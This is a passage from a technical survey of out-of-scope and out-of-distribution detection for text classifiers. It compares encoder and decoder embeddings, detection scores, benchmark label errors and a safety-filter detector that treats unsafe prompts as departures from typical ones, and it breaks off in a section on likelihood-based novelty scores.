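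The low recall with a threshold is partly due to how Larson and colleagues chose the threshold. They picked the value with the best validation score across all intents, counting out-of-scope as one more intent. The validation set had 3,000 valid requests and only 100 out-of-scope ones, so if the score was overall accuracy, it favoured a threshold that flagged few requests. In the experiments of Podolskiy and colleagues, even a bag-of-words model caught 56% of out-of-scope requests when the threshold flagged 5% of valid ones. BERT Base with Mahalanobis distance caught 87.5% at the same 5% rate. BERT's 52.3% recall therefore doesn't reliably show how well its scores separate valid requests from out-of-scope ones.

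### Unsupported requests from the same domain

Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, argue that CLINC150's out-of-scope requests are too easy. They checked 100 of them and found that only four concerned banking and none concerned credit cards. An assistant that handles only banking would therefore rarely face a request in this test that it could confuse with a supported one. This doesn't show that the requests are easy for the full 150-intent classifier, which covers eight domains besides banking and credit cards.

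Researchers built harder tests from the banking and credit card domains of CLINC150, which have 15 intents each. In each domain, they held out five intents that closely resembled some of the other ten. In banking, for example, they held out questions about when a bill is due but kept questions about how much it is. They also held out 27 of BANKING77's 77 intents at random. For comparison, they tested the same classifiers on CLINC150's ordinary out-of-scope requests.

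The classifiers learned from only five or ten requests per intent and rejected a request when its MSP fell below a threshold. This threshold maximised the sum of accuracy on valid requests and recall on unsupported ones on a development set containing both. The table gives accuracy on valid requests, then recall on unsupported ones (both in %), with ten training requests per intent. ALBERT and ELECTRA are variants of BERT, and ToD-BERT is BERT pretrained further on task-oriented dialogues.

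| Encoder | CLINC150 banking, held-out intents | CLINC150 banking, general requests | BANKING77, held-out intents | BANKING77, general requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 77.8 / 77.6 | 77.8 / 90.6 | 27.3 / 87.6 | 30.5 / 92.7 |
| BERT | 77.5 / 87.5 | 77.5 / 96.8 | 52.5 / 77.3 | 64.2 / 91.4 |
| ELECTRA | 79.5 / 85.2 | 79.5 / 94.8 | 40.1 / 84.0 | 40.1 / 97.6 |
| RoBERTa | 76.6 / 86.4 | 89.2 / 95.6 | 59.7 / 79.1 | 70.3 / 94.0 |
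| ToD-BERT | 80.7 / 79.5 | 86.5 / 96.0 | 54.3 / 76.9 | 60.6 / 94.9 |

Recall alone can mislead because the threshold differs between tests. ALBERT has the highest recall on BANKING77's held-out intents, but it classifies only 27.3% of valid requests correctly. An untrained detector that flagged every request would have 100% recall and 0% accuracy on valid requests, for an average of 50%. ALBERT's average is only slightly better, at 57%.

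The comparison is fairest when accuracy on valid requests is the same in both tests, which suggests the same threshold. This happened in 11 of the 30 comparisons across encoders, datasets and training sizes, and in all 11, recall was 8 to 19 points lower on held-out intents than on unsupported requests. For example, with five training requests per intent, RoBERTa's accuracy in the banking domain was 83.8% in both tests, but its recall was 97.0% on unsupported requests and 78.4% on held-out intents, so it missed about seven times as large a share of the requests with held-out intents.

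Precision also fell in the same example, from 92.9% to 78.6%, mainly because the test had only 350 requests from held-out intents, compared with 1,000 general ones. With 1,000 requests from held-out intents, precision would have been about 91%.

RoBERTa had the best combined result on BANKING77, but BERT, ELECTRA and RoBERTa were within about a point of one another on the held-out banking intents of CLINC150. ToD-BERT, which had extra training on dialogues, did not consistently outperform RoBERTa. Zhang and colleagues also tried contrastive training methods and found no promising improvement.

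More training data does not necessarily help with confusable requests. When Zhang and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the full banking training set, it became more confident on requests with held-out intents. It usually confused each held-out intent with one or two particular supported intents.

One experiment tested whether shared keywords caused these confusions between intents by hiding the five words that each confusable pair had most in common. Most of the confusions remained. In one request about when a water bill was due, the hidden words included "need", "know", "pay" and "bill", but RoBERTa still assigned it to the bill-balance intent with 84% confidence. However, "water" was still visible and probably suggests a bill more than any other supported intent, which weakens this example as evidence against the keyword explanation.

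### Confidence and density

In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora and colleagues compared a confidence score with a density score on 14 pairs of datasets. The confidence score was MSP from a fine-tuned RoBERTa, and the density score was perplexity from a GPT-2 fine-tuned on the ID text. Perplexity is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. It consistently did better than MSP on background shifts, while MSP did better on semantic shifts.

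MSP tends to miss a change of style or source because these do not affect the label. Perplexity depends on every word, so it is sensitive to a new style, but variation in ordinary words can hide a small change in meaning.

Suppose the log-probability of each word in a ten-word request varies independently with a standard deviation of 2. The total then has a standard deviation of about 6.3. If an unsupported request differs from a supported one only in one word, whose log-probability is lower by 3, the AUROC is only about 63%, assuming normal distributions. If a change of style instead lowers the log-probability of nine words by 1 each, the AUROC is about 84%. The single word could still greatly affect a classifier's confidence if it determines the intent.

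Arora and colleagues did not test intent datasets, but their explanation fits the results on CLINC150, whose out-of-scope requests have the same style as the valid ones. On CLINC150, the fine-tuned GPT-2 that Wu and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 89.8%, compared with 97.1% for RoBERTa with MSP. Both kinds of score generally failed on challenge data, which are examples designed to expose a classifier's weaknesses.

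### A benchmark of eight detectors

Some scores do well on both kinds of shift. Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023), in *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, tested eight methods on a fine-tuned RoBERTa Base, none of which needed OOD examples or changes to the classifier. Besides MSP, energy and nearest-neighbour distance, they included five methods from image research:

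- ReAct limits unusually large values inside the network before computing the score.
- GradNorm uses the size of the gradient in the classification layer.
- KL matching compares the predicted probabilities with the average pattern for each label.
- DICE uses only some of the final layer's weights.
- ViM combines the logits with the part of the embedding that lies outside the main directions of ID variation.

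The table gives AUROC (%). The first column uses new HuffPost categories as OOD text. The second tests semantic shift and averages six pairings of computer, politics and sports newsgroups. The third tests background shift and averages six pairings of SST-2, IMDB and Yelp reviews.

| Score | New HuffPost categories | Other newsgroup subjects | Other review sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 74.2 | 93.0 | 81.9 |
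| Energy | 77.6 | 95.7 | 81.3 |
| ReAct | 77.5 | 95.6 | 81.7 |
| GradNorm | 77.2 | 95.2 | 72.2 |
| KL matching | 62.9 | 78.2 | 49.7 |
| DICE | 58.2 | 53.3 | 47.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 80.1 | 96.6 | 92.3 |
| ViM | 79.9 | 98.1 | 91.2 |

Energy, ReAct and GradNorm beat MSP only on semantic shifts. Nearest-neighbour distance and ViM, which both use the embedding, beat it on all three types of shift, with the largest gain on background shift. The embedding evidently retains some information about style and source that the classifier's confidence doesn't reflect. Baran and colleagues didn't tune the settings recommended in the original papers, so DICE and KL matching might do better with settings chosen for text.

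The two semantic tests differ greatly in difficulty. A sports post looks very different from a computer post, whereas news stories from a new category have the same publisher, length and style as the known ones. No method exceeded 80.1% on the new categories, so a high average for "semantic shift" may be a poor guide to how well a method detects unsupported requests that closely resemble supported ones.

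Baran and colleagues also made nonsense texts by shuffling words among the stories within each known HuffPost category. Nearest-neighbour distance separated these texts from real stories with an AUROC of only 67.6%, and MSP with 59.0%. In this task, RoBERTa seems to rely heavily on which words are present. That would make it hard to reject unsupported requests that use familiar words.

### The requests that detectors get wrong

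Podolskiy and colleagues examined the mistakes of their best detector, RoBERTa with Mahalanobis distance. One of its most serious apparent errors on CLINC150 was accepting "give me the weather forecast for today". The dataset labels this request out of scope even though weather is one of its intents, so the detector was right to accept it.

The detector also accepted a question about Jennifer Aniston's age, matching it to the intent for asking the assistant's age. This was a real mistake because the questions need different answers, despite their similar wording.

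On SNIPS, difficulty depends heavily on which intents researchers hold out. For example, one intent covers searches for film screenings and another covers searches for creative works, such as films and books. A classifier trained on the first but not the second gets little practice telling them apart. At a threshold that accepted 95% of valid requests, the detector accepted an average of 11.2% of out-of-scope requests, with a standard deviation of 10.5 points across runs. Methods tested on different SNIPS splits are therefore hard to compare.

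On ROSTD, some errors occurred because valid test requests used different vocabulary from the training requests. The detector can flag a supported request only because the user words it in an unfamiliar way.

### How much wrong labels limit the scores

Suppose a share a of the requests labelled unsupported are really supported, and a share b of those labelled supported are really unsupported. A detector that always recognised the true status, but could not distinguish wrongly labelled requests from others with the same true status, would score

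AUROC = 1 − (a + b)/2

The weather request still had the wrong label when Löwe and Silcock used CLINC150's test set in 2026. They also found eight mislabelled requests that match none of the supported intents. Five were requests to change the name on a credit card account, labelled as requests to change a PIN. The other three were about a lost school report card and were labelled as reports of a lost bank card.

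The known labeling errors, one among 1,000 out-of-scope requests and eight among 4,500 valid ones, would limit a perfect detector to an AUROC of 99.9%, though they are examples and not a full count. For wrong labels to explain all of RoBERTa's 1.6-point shortfall from a perfect AUROC, the error rates in the two groups would have to add up to 3.2%, for example 32 wrong labels among the out-of-scope requests and none among the valid ones. The known errors are too few to explain most of the detector's failures or the 1.3-point difference between MSP and Mahalanobis distance.

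Label noise may be a much larger problem in BANKING77. Ying and Thomas (2022), in *Label Errors in BANKING77*, used two automated methods to look for errors in its 10,003 training requests. One compared the labels with a classifier's predictions and flagged 965 requests. The other looked for very similar requests with different labels and flagged 590. Together they flagged about 14% of the requests, including 127 flagged by both. Removing the flagged requests raised a classifier's accuracy from 88.2% to 92.4%.

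That increase does not prove that the labels were wrong. Ying and Thomas had not yet checked the flagged requests by hand, and the methods probably also flag difficult requests that are correctly labelled. Removing these from both the training and test data would raise accuracy even if every label were right.

Some of the labels in BANKING77 are a clear problem for held-out-intent tests. "How long will it take for me to get my card?" is labeled as a question about a card's arrival, while "Can you tell me how long it takes for a new card to come?" is labeled as a question about a delivery estimate. In Zhang and colleagues' BANKING77 test, the first intent is supported and the second is held out. If the test requests are labeled similarly, a detector must accept one question and reject another that means almost the same thing.

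If 14% of the test labels were wrong and the correct labels were spread evenly over the other 76 intents, about 9% of requests with held-out labels would actually be supported, and about 5% of requests with supported labels would actually be unsupported. A perfect detector's AUROC would then be about 93%. This limit depends on which intents researchers hold out, because easily confused intents could fall on the same side of the split more or less often than an even spread implies.

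### Newer datasets

Researchers still use the old labels, partly to keep their results comparable. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) acknowledges the criticism of BANKING77 but uses the original labels for this reason. The repository that Larson and colleagues maintain for CLINC150 lists no corrected version.

Researchers still test later methods on the same datasets. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) uses CLINC150, StackOverflow and BANKING77, but divides each into new training, validation and test sets, which makes its results harder to compare with earlier ones. On CLINC150, a new division could also put requests from the same crowd worker into both the training and test sets, which Larson and colleagues deliberately avoided.

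Tests on requests from real users are less common. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) uses 6,492 requests from users of a deployed assistant, labelled by hand with 42 intents. It also uses HINT3, a public collection from 2020 with data from three live chatbots for a mattress shop, a fitness supplement shop and a gaming service. HINT3's test sets contain many out-of-scope requests from users, so they avoid the artificial choice of which intents to hold out.

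Labels remain uncertain even when the requests are real. HINT3 has no public guidelines defining its intents, so the 2025 work used GPT-3.5 to write definitions from each intent's name and training examples. A definition can easily be too narrow. In Löwe and Silcock's test, a description covered asking why an account was blocked but not how to unblock it, so the language model rejected a valid request to unfreeze an account.

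In conversations between several people, whether an utterance expresses a supported intent can depend on what others have said. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) uses two datasets of such conversations, both of which include out-of-scope utterances. MIntRec2.0 has 30 intents and dialogue from television shows, while MPGT has eight intents and 29 conversations between users and a hospital's receptionist robot.

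## Embeddings from decoder-only language models compared with fine-tuned encoders

Most of the classifiers in the experiments above are encoders with at most a few hundred million parameters. Developers also build classifiers on decoder-only models, which are now far larger. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes that the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar text has become blurry for these models because they learn from so much of the web. But for a classifier, the task data still define what is ID. This section compares how well decoder and encoder embeddings separate that data from everything else.

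### How a decoder classifies text

Developers can replace the layer that predicts the next token with a new layer that has one output per label, as they would with an encoder. Alternatively, they can train the decoder to write the name of the label. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, took the second approach with LLaMA. They put each text into a template that ends with a heading for the answer, and trained the model to continue with the label's name. For a name with tokens x₁ to x_L, training maximises

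p(name | text) = p(x₁ | text) · p(x₂ | text, x₁) · … · p(x_L | text, x₁, …, x_{L−1})

Only the tokens of the name count towards the loss. Training uses LoRA, which saves compute by keeping the original weights fixed and training small matrices inserted into each layer.

MSP and energy need one number per label, but label names can have several tokens. Liu and colleagues used only the first token of each name, such as "posi" for "positive", and renamed any label that began with the same token as another.

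The distance scores were computed from the vector of the last token, the only one in a decoder that can reflect the whole text. However, pretraining trains this vector to predict the next token, which does not guarantee that it summarizes the text well.

### LLaMA under far and near shifts

In the far-shift tests, the ID data were SST-2 or 20 Newsgroups and the OOD texts came from unrelated datasets. In the near-shift tests, half the intents in the banking or travel domain of CLINC150 were ID and the other half were OOD. The table gives AUROC (%) for LLaMA-7B when frozen and after fine-tuning on all the training data.

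| ID data | Mahalanobis | Cosine | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 99.1 / 99.3 | 99.0 / 99.3 | 90.5 / 94.7 | 36.8 / 96.1 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 99.7 / 99.5 | 99.8 / 99.3 | 44.1 / 95.9 | 57.1 / 96.8 |
| CLINC150 banking | 89.6 / 95.8 | 89.1 / 96.4 | 72.0 / 93.6 | 72.2 / 93.0 |
| CLINC150 travel | 89.5 / 98.0 | 88.7 / 97.8 | 58.4 / 94.2 | 63.7 / 94.8 |

MSP and energy mostly did badly on the frozen model because it had not yet been fine-tuned to answer with a label name. The distance scores were nearly perfect on far shifts without any fine-tuning. On 20 Newsgroups, a frozen RoBERTa Large encoder did at least as well, with an AUROC of 99.8% using either distance score.

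The SST-2 result is more impressive. With Mahalanobis distance, the frozen RoBERTa Large accepted 15.2% of the OOD texts as in-distribution, and LLaMA-7B accepted none. Text length is also a much weaker clue to whether a text is OOD here than with newsgroup posts.

Fine-tuning helped most on near shifts. With cosine similarity, it reduced the share of unsupported banking requests that LLaMA-7B accepted from 58.7% to 14.7%. Model size also mattered for frozen models, and Mahalanobis distance reached 95.1% on banking with the frozen 65-billion-parameter LLaMA.

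With Mahalanobis distance, a fine-tuned RoBERTa Large had an AUROC of 82.1% on the banking test, compared with 95.8% for the fine-tuned LLaMA-7B. RoBERTa assigned most requests about bills, such as "what are my bills this month", to the intent for checking a bank balance. LLaMA usually flagged them as unsupported, but it accepted a request for "the balance on my bills".

### Few examples and low-precision weights

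Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on one, five or ten examples per class, and gave the detector the same number of ID texts as a reference. The table shows the results on the banking test, in per cent.

| Examples per class | Classification accuracy | Mahalanobis AUROC | Cosine AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.9 | 50.0 | 90.5 |
| 5 | 88.2 | 86.3 | 96.2 |
| 10 | 94.9 | 93.7 | 96.8 |
| All | 97.3 | 95.8 | 96.4 |

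Mahalanobis distance cannot be used with one example per class. Each text is its own class mean, so every deviation from the mean is zero, and so is the covariance matrix. The form of shrinkage Talur and colleagues used would not help, because the average variance it mixes in is also zero. Cosine similarity can still be used because it requires only a text to compare with.

Out-of-distribution detection worked well even when the model classified poorly. With one example per class on SST-2, the model's accuracy was 53.5%, close to guessing, but cosine similarity still had an AUROC of 95.4%. The frozen model's embeddings already separated film reviews from the other datasets, and one example of each label was enough to locate the reviews in embedding space.

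Storing the weights with less precision saves memory but can harm detection. For the frozen LLaMA-7B on SST-2, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 99.1% at full precision and 99.0% with 16-bit weights. With 8-bit weights, AUROC fell to 95.5%, which means the detector misranked five times as many pairs of in-distribution and out-of-distribution examples as at full precision. This was a single test, and fine-tuning with 8-bit weights might recover some of the loss.

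### Writing the label compared with adding a head

Uppaal and colleagues found that fine-tuning RoBERTa makes distance scores worse at detecting far shifts. Liu and colleagues found the same problem in LLaMA when they replaced its next-token layer with a classification head. When they instead trained LLaMA to generate label names, it overfitted less and OOD detection improved with every score, especially the distance scores.

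Their plots show that the ID texts still form one cluster per class when the model learns to generate the labels as text, but the clusters stay separate from the OOD texts. One possible reason is that the pretrained model already has an output for every word, so "positive" and "negative" are represented in its embedding space before fine-tuning starts. A new classification head starts with random weights, so the model may have to rearrange its embeddings more to fit it.

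The evidence for this difference comes from one dataset, SST-2, which has only two labels. Models trained to generate labels as text can still overfit. In some far-shift tests, detection with MSP and energy got worse as training continued, both with one example per class and with the full training set.

### Anisotropy as an explanation

Liu and colleagues attribute the success of cosine similarity to the way LLaMA's embeddings spread out. Embeddings are anisotropic when they point in similar directions and so occupy a narrow cone. To measure this, they averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of n texts:

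anisotropy = [1/(n² − n)] · | sum over i of sum over j ≠ i of cos(zᵢ, zⱼ) |

On CLINC150, the typical cosine similarity between two requests was 0.473 for LLaMA-7B and 0.999 for RoBERTa Large, which correspond to angles of about 62° and 2°. The argument is that cosine similarity can't distinguish texts well when all the angles are tiny.

LLaMA's embeddings are less anisotropic than RoBERTa's, but they are far from evenly spread. Evenly spread embeddings would have an average cosine similarity close to 0, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles to each other.

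The measure is also a poor indicator of how easily texts can be told apart. For a large set of texts, it almost equals the squared length of the mean of the embeddings, each first scaled to length 1. A high value therefore means the embeddings share a large component. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) describes earlier research that found such a shared vector in common word embeddings. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (2021) likewise attributes the high cosine similarities in transformers to a few very large coordinates.

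A component shared by all embeddings shrinks the differences between their cosines but can leave the order of the cosines unchanged. Suppose the reference text is at (1, 0), an ID text at (1, 0.5) and an OOD text at (−1, 0). Their cosines with the reference are 0.89 and −1. Adding a third coordinate of 30 to all three raises the cosines to 0.9999 and 0.9978. The embeddings are now extremely anisotropic, but the ID text still has the higher cosine, so AUROC, which depends only on the order, is unchanged.

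RoBERTa's results support this objection. On 20 Newsgroups, cosine similarity had an AUROC of 99.8% with the frozen RoBERTa Large, even though the model's embeddings lie in a narrow cone. On SST-2, cosine similarity did worse than Mahalanobis distance (91.9% against 97.1%), so anisotropy may hurt detection somewhat when the differences between texts are subtler.

Another problem is that the value of 0.999 describes RoBERTa before fine-tuning, whereas the 13.7-point gap on banking requests is for a fine-tuned RoBERTa. Fine-tuning widens the cone, and Podolskiy and colleagues found that the class means of their fine-tuned RoBERTa on CLINC150 were almost at right angles to one another. It is therefore doubtful that a narrow cone explains why the fine-tuned model confuses bills with bank balances.

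Mahalanobis distance provides a rough test of whether anisotropy is the main problem, because it subtracts the class means and evens out the variance in different directions. If it is, switching to this score should close most of the gap. On the banking test, the switch raised the fine-tuned RoBERTa's AUROC from 79.3% to 82.1%, closing only 2.8 of the 17.1 points that separated it from LLaMA with cosine similarity.

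The difference between cosine similarity and Mahalanobis distance is also smaller than the argument implies. With the full data, the two differed by less than a point for LLaMA-7B in all eight comparisons, and Mahalanobis distance was ahead more often. Cosine similarity had a large advantage only when examples were scarce, because Mahalanobis distance then relied on a poor covariance estimate. Even the full banking test had only about 150 reference requests for estimating the covariance of 4,096-dimensional embeddings.

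Other research suggests that the decoder architecture is unlikely to prevent anisotropy. *Shrink the longest* (2025) cites an earlier finding that GPT-2, a decoder, is highly anisotropic, like BERT. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) found anisotropy in character-level models and in transformers for images and audio.

The experiments in *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* cast doubt on whether correcting anisotropy helps much, partly because embeddings can already be well spread within local clusters. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites work showing that spreading embeddings perfectly evenly can conflict with clustering and linear classification. A detector that measures distance to known classes depends on those clusters.

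### What else separates LLaMA from RoBERTa

LLaMA-7B has about 20 times as many parameters as RoBERTa Large. The two models also differ in pretraining data and objective, and Liu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B to generate labels. Because the comparison changes all of these factors at once, any of them could account for the gap on near shifts.

After the same fine-tuning on the banking intents, Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 92.1% with OPT-6.7B, 95.8% with LLaMA-7B and 96.7% with LLaMA2-7B. The three decoders are nearly the same size and were all pretrained to predict the next token, so the 4.6-point range probably reflects their pretraining data and training recipes.

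The RoBERTa result on banking also looks unusually weak, with an AUROC of 67.0% using MSP after training on all the data. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues trained RoBERTa on only five requests per banking intent, and its MSP results on their closely matched held-out intents imply an AUROC of about 81% or more, assuming an ROC curve of the usual shape. The splits differ, but a better-trained RoBERTa might well have come closer to LLaMA.

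LLaMA's advantage in the far-shift comparison also depends largely on the encoder's training loss. With SST-2 as ID, the fine-tuned LLaMA-7B accepted 0.4% of OOD texts. Zhou and colleagues' RoBERTa Large accepted 18.3% when trained with cross-entropy alone, but only 0.6% with their margin loss.

### Decoders trained to produce embeddings

Developers who only need a text's embedding often use models trained to produce embeddings. These models are commonly trained with a contrastive method that pulls together texts with related meanings, rather than texts with the same task label. *TEXT-ADBENCH* (Xiao and Fan, 2026) compared such models with older ones on anomaly detection, treating some classes of a dataset as normal and others as anomalies. The detectors learned only from unlabelled normal texts.

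The decoder embeddings come from versions of LLaMA and Mistral made with LLM2Vec, a method that lets each token attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones and trains the model to fill in masked tokens. Some versions received further contrastive training, either without labels or on labelled pairs of related texts. The table gives AUROC (%) averaged over 10 detectors and 12 tests, five of which come from one collection of Wikipedia entries.

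| Embedding | Last token | Average of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | – | 66.1 |
| BERT Large | – | 67.7 |
| LLaMA-2, masked tokens only | 60.7 | 62.7 |
| LLaMA-2, contrastive without labels | 79.8 | 73.9 |
| LLaMA-2, contrastive with labels | 80.8 | 78.0 |
| LLaMA-3, masked tokens only | 75.6 | 71.1 |
| LLaMA-3, contrastive without labels | 68.3 | 71.3 |
| LLaMA-3, contrastive with labels | 79.2 | 80.8 |
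| Mistral, masked tokens only | 76.2 | 71.4 |
| Mistral, contrastive without labels | 76.3 | 69.1 |
| Mistral, contrastive with labels | 79.3 | 76.3 |

OpenAI's three embedding models averaged between 76.1% and 77.9%, but did better than most of the others on AUPR.

A decoder's size evidently does not guarantee good embeddings, since LLaMA-2 did worse than BERT and even GloVe before contrastive training. Contrastive training on labelled pairs brought all three decoders to about 80%, while training without labels made LLaMA-3's last-token embedding worse. Using the last token's embedding worked better than averaging the embeddings of all tokens in six of the nine decoder versions, although in these versions every token can reflect the whole text.

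BERT had no contrastive training, so the benchmark doesn't show how well an encoder would do with the same training. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2025) offer a closer comparison in *TAD-Bench*. They included MiniLM, a small encoder trained contrastively on sentence pairs, and two ordinary decoders, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose token vectors they averaged. The other models were BERT Base, three OpenAI models, and stella, a 400-million-parameter embedding model.

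The table gives AUROC (%) with INNE, one of the two detectors that ranked highest across OpenAI's embeddings. INNE draws balls around a sample of texts and treats a text in a sparse region as unusual.

| Embedding | Email spam | SMS spam | COVID-19 fake news | False political claims | Hate speech | Offensive tweets | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 77.3 | 65.0 | 80.1 | 63.6 | 48.5 | 47.4 | 63.7 |
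| MiniLM | 95.3 | 57.4 | 80.4 | 66.0 | 42.2 | 48.2 | 64.9 |
| stella | 82.7 | 69.3 | 83.7 | 53.3 | 33.3 | 45.3 | 61.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 88.4 | 59.4 | 78.3 | 63.4 | 49.0 | 46.9 | 64.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 91.2 | 70.7 | 81.6 | 69.4 | 47.0 | 39.2 | 66.5 |
| OpenAI ada-002 | 85.1 | 80.3 | 85.3 | 73.8 | 48.2 | 51.0 | 70.6 |
| OpenAI 3-small | 86.7 | 60.8 | 91.9 | 72.0 | 44.9 | 53.8 | 68.3 |
| OpenAI 3-large | 82.3 | 59.7 | 92.6 | 68.8 | 42.0 | 51.7 | 66.2 |

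OpenAI's older ada-002 model had the best mean, ahead of its larger successor. The two ordinary decoders were within three points of BERT Base, and MiniLM had the best result on email spam. Stella, also a dedicated embedding model, had the lowest mean. Model type alone therefore predicts little, at least at these sizes. A developer would have to compare embeddings on the kind of text the system will receive.

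### Why simple detectors are enough

Xiao and Fan compared seven simple detectors with three that train a neural network on the embeddings. With the best embedding for each dataset, nearest-neighbour distance averaged 90.7% AUROC and an autoencoder averaged 89.5%. The autoencoder learns to compress and reconstruct normal embeddings, then flags any embedding it reconstructs badly. Xiao and Fan explain that good embeddings already place unusual texts far from normal ones, which leaves little for a further network to learn.

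These averages overstate every detector's performance, because they are for the best of 33 embeddings, chosen using the test results. Averaged over all the embeddings, the autoencoder scored 78.9%, the local outlier factor (another simple method) 78.3%, and nearest-neighbour distance 77.7%. With BERT's embeddings, the local outlier factor scored highest, at 76.3%. Complex detectors therefore had no clear advantage even when the embeddings were weaker.

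Cao and colleagues also rank nearest-neighbour distance among the most robust methods, but on SMS spam its AUROC was between 17% and 37% with the OpenAI, Llama, Qwen and stella embeddings. This is probably because their reference set contained the spam. Spam messages resemble one another, so the nearest neighbour of a spam message is often another spam message, and the small distance makes both look normal. ECOD, which detects extreme values in each dimension separately, reached 88.2% with ada-002.

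Xiao and Fan used only legitimate messages as the reference, and nearest-neighbour distance averaged 74.6% on the same kind of spam. With BERT it still reached only 33.4%, so a clean reference set did not always prevent the failure.

### Why spam is easier than hate speech

In *TAD-Bench*, many combinations of embedding and detector exceeded 80% AUROC on spam, but few exceeded 60% on hate speech or offensive tweets. Spam often contains web addresses, nonsense words or deliberate misspellings. Cao and colleagues give the example of an email that advertises painkillers with most of the drug names garbled, and its embedding lies at the edge of the space. The embedding of a tweet claiming that supporters of #MeToo "are all racist" lies among those of ordinary tweets. The tweet uses common words, and whether it counts as offensive depends on context outside the text.

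Xiao and Fan had similar difficulty with sentiment. When they treated positive IMDB reviews as normal and negative ones as anomalies, most embeddings averaged close to 50%. Both kinds of review discuss the same subjects in the same style, and nothing in a training set of only positive reviews indicates that sentiment is the difference that matters.

A language model can sometimes tell anomalous texts from normal ones when prompted directly. Xiao and Fan showed Mistral-7B 100 normal texts and asked it to score new ones. Its AUROC was 73.1% on IMDB and 82.1% on SST-2, compared with about 55% for detectors using Mistral's embeddings on the same samples. Across all 12 tests, however, Mistral's own scores had an average AUROC of only 55.9%, while an autoencoder using its embeddings averaged 81.1%.

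### Unsafe prompts as departures from typical ones

*TRUST THE TYPICAL* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to prompts sent to language models. Most safety filters learn from examples of harmful prompts and can miss new kinds. The paper's detector, T3, learns only from ordinary prompts (about 40,000) and treats harmful prompts as departures from these.

T3 embeds prompts with three models and computes four features of a new prompt from each model's embeddings. For the first two, it draws a ball around every safe reference prompt, just large enough to contain that prompt's k nearest safe neighbours. It records whether any of these balls contain the new prompt, and how many do. For the other two, it draws a ball around the new prompt that reaches its k nearest neighbours in the test set, and records whether any safe reference prompts fall inside, and what share do.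 A Gaussian mixture or a one-class support vector machine, fitted to the features of safe prompts, then turns the new prompt's 12 features into a score.

On OffensEval, a set of offensive tweets, the support vector version of T3 had an AUROC of 99.4%. When set to catch 95% of the harmful texts, it flagged 2.0% of the safe prompts, while the best of the other filters, Google's Perspective API, flagged 51.7%. On Civil Comments, a set of online comments, Perspective had a slightly lower false positive rate than T3 (14.1% against 17.2%).

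These tests have the same weakness as other far-shift tests. The safe texts are instructions written for an AI assistant, and many of the harmful ones are tweets or comments, so a detector could reject a tweet for being a tweet rather than for being harmful. Testing T3 on harmless tweets would show how much of its success depends on this, but Ganguly and colleagues don't report such a test.

T3 did much worse when harmful prompts looked like ordinary requests. On XSTest, whose prompts are short questions to an assistant, T3's two versions had AUROCs of 58.0% and 67.9%, compared with 84.2% for DuoGuard, a filter trained on harmful examples. On pairs of preferred and rejected assistant responses, no method did significantly better than chance, which Ganguly and colleagues attribute to toxic content in the preferred responses. They also report an AUROC of 98% on harmful requests disguised as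 students' questions, though the disguise may follow a recognisable pattern.

Two of the four features also depend on which other prompts are in the test set. Without those two features, the share of safe prompts flagged rose from about 1–2% to 20–35%. A deployed filter that handles one prompt at a time has no test set to draw neighbours from, and a stream of mostly safe prompts would give different neighbours from a benchmark with many harmful ones. The published error rates may therefore not hold in normal use.

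When Ganguly and colleagues used embeddings from large language models to separate safe from toxic text, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 94.4%, compared with 73.3% for straight-line distance from the mean. This gap suggests that the embeddings vary more in some directions than in others, because otherwise the two distances would rank texts in the same order. The paper nonetheless repeats the claim that such embeddings spread evenly in all directions.

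## Language model likelihoods as a novelty score

A decoder-only model learns to predict the next token, so it can assign a probability to any text. A low probability may indicate that the text is unfamiliar, which makes it another possible sign of novelty besides the distance between embeddings. This score requires no labels or classifier.

### From token predictions to a score

The probability of a text with tokens x₁ to x_T is the product of the model's predictions:

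p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short request probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2. The request has a probability of 0.01 and a log-probability of about −4.61, or −1.535 per token. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative of this per-token average, which is about 4.64. This corresponds to the same average uncertainty as a choice among 4.64 equally likely tokens.

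The simplest novelty score is s(x) = −log p(x). Training on ID text raises the probability of such text, which leaves less for all other text because the probabilities of all possible texts add up to 1. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa et al., 2018) traces the idea of rejecting low-probability inputs to a 1994 paper by Bishop and shows that it can fail badly.

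### The failure in image models

Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow, a model that computes an exact probability density for an image, on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 and then used it to score photographs of house numbers. They repeated the test by training a model on pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and scoring handwritten digits (MNIST). The table gives the average number of bits required to encode each value in an image under the model, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

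| Training images | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.96 | 1.83 (digits) |

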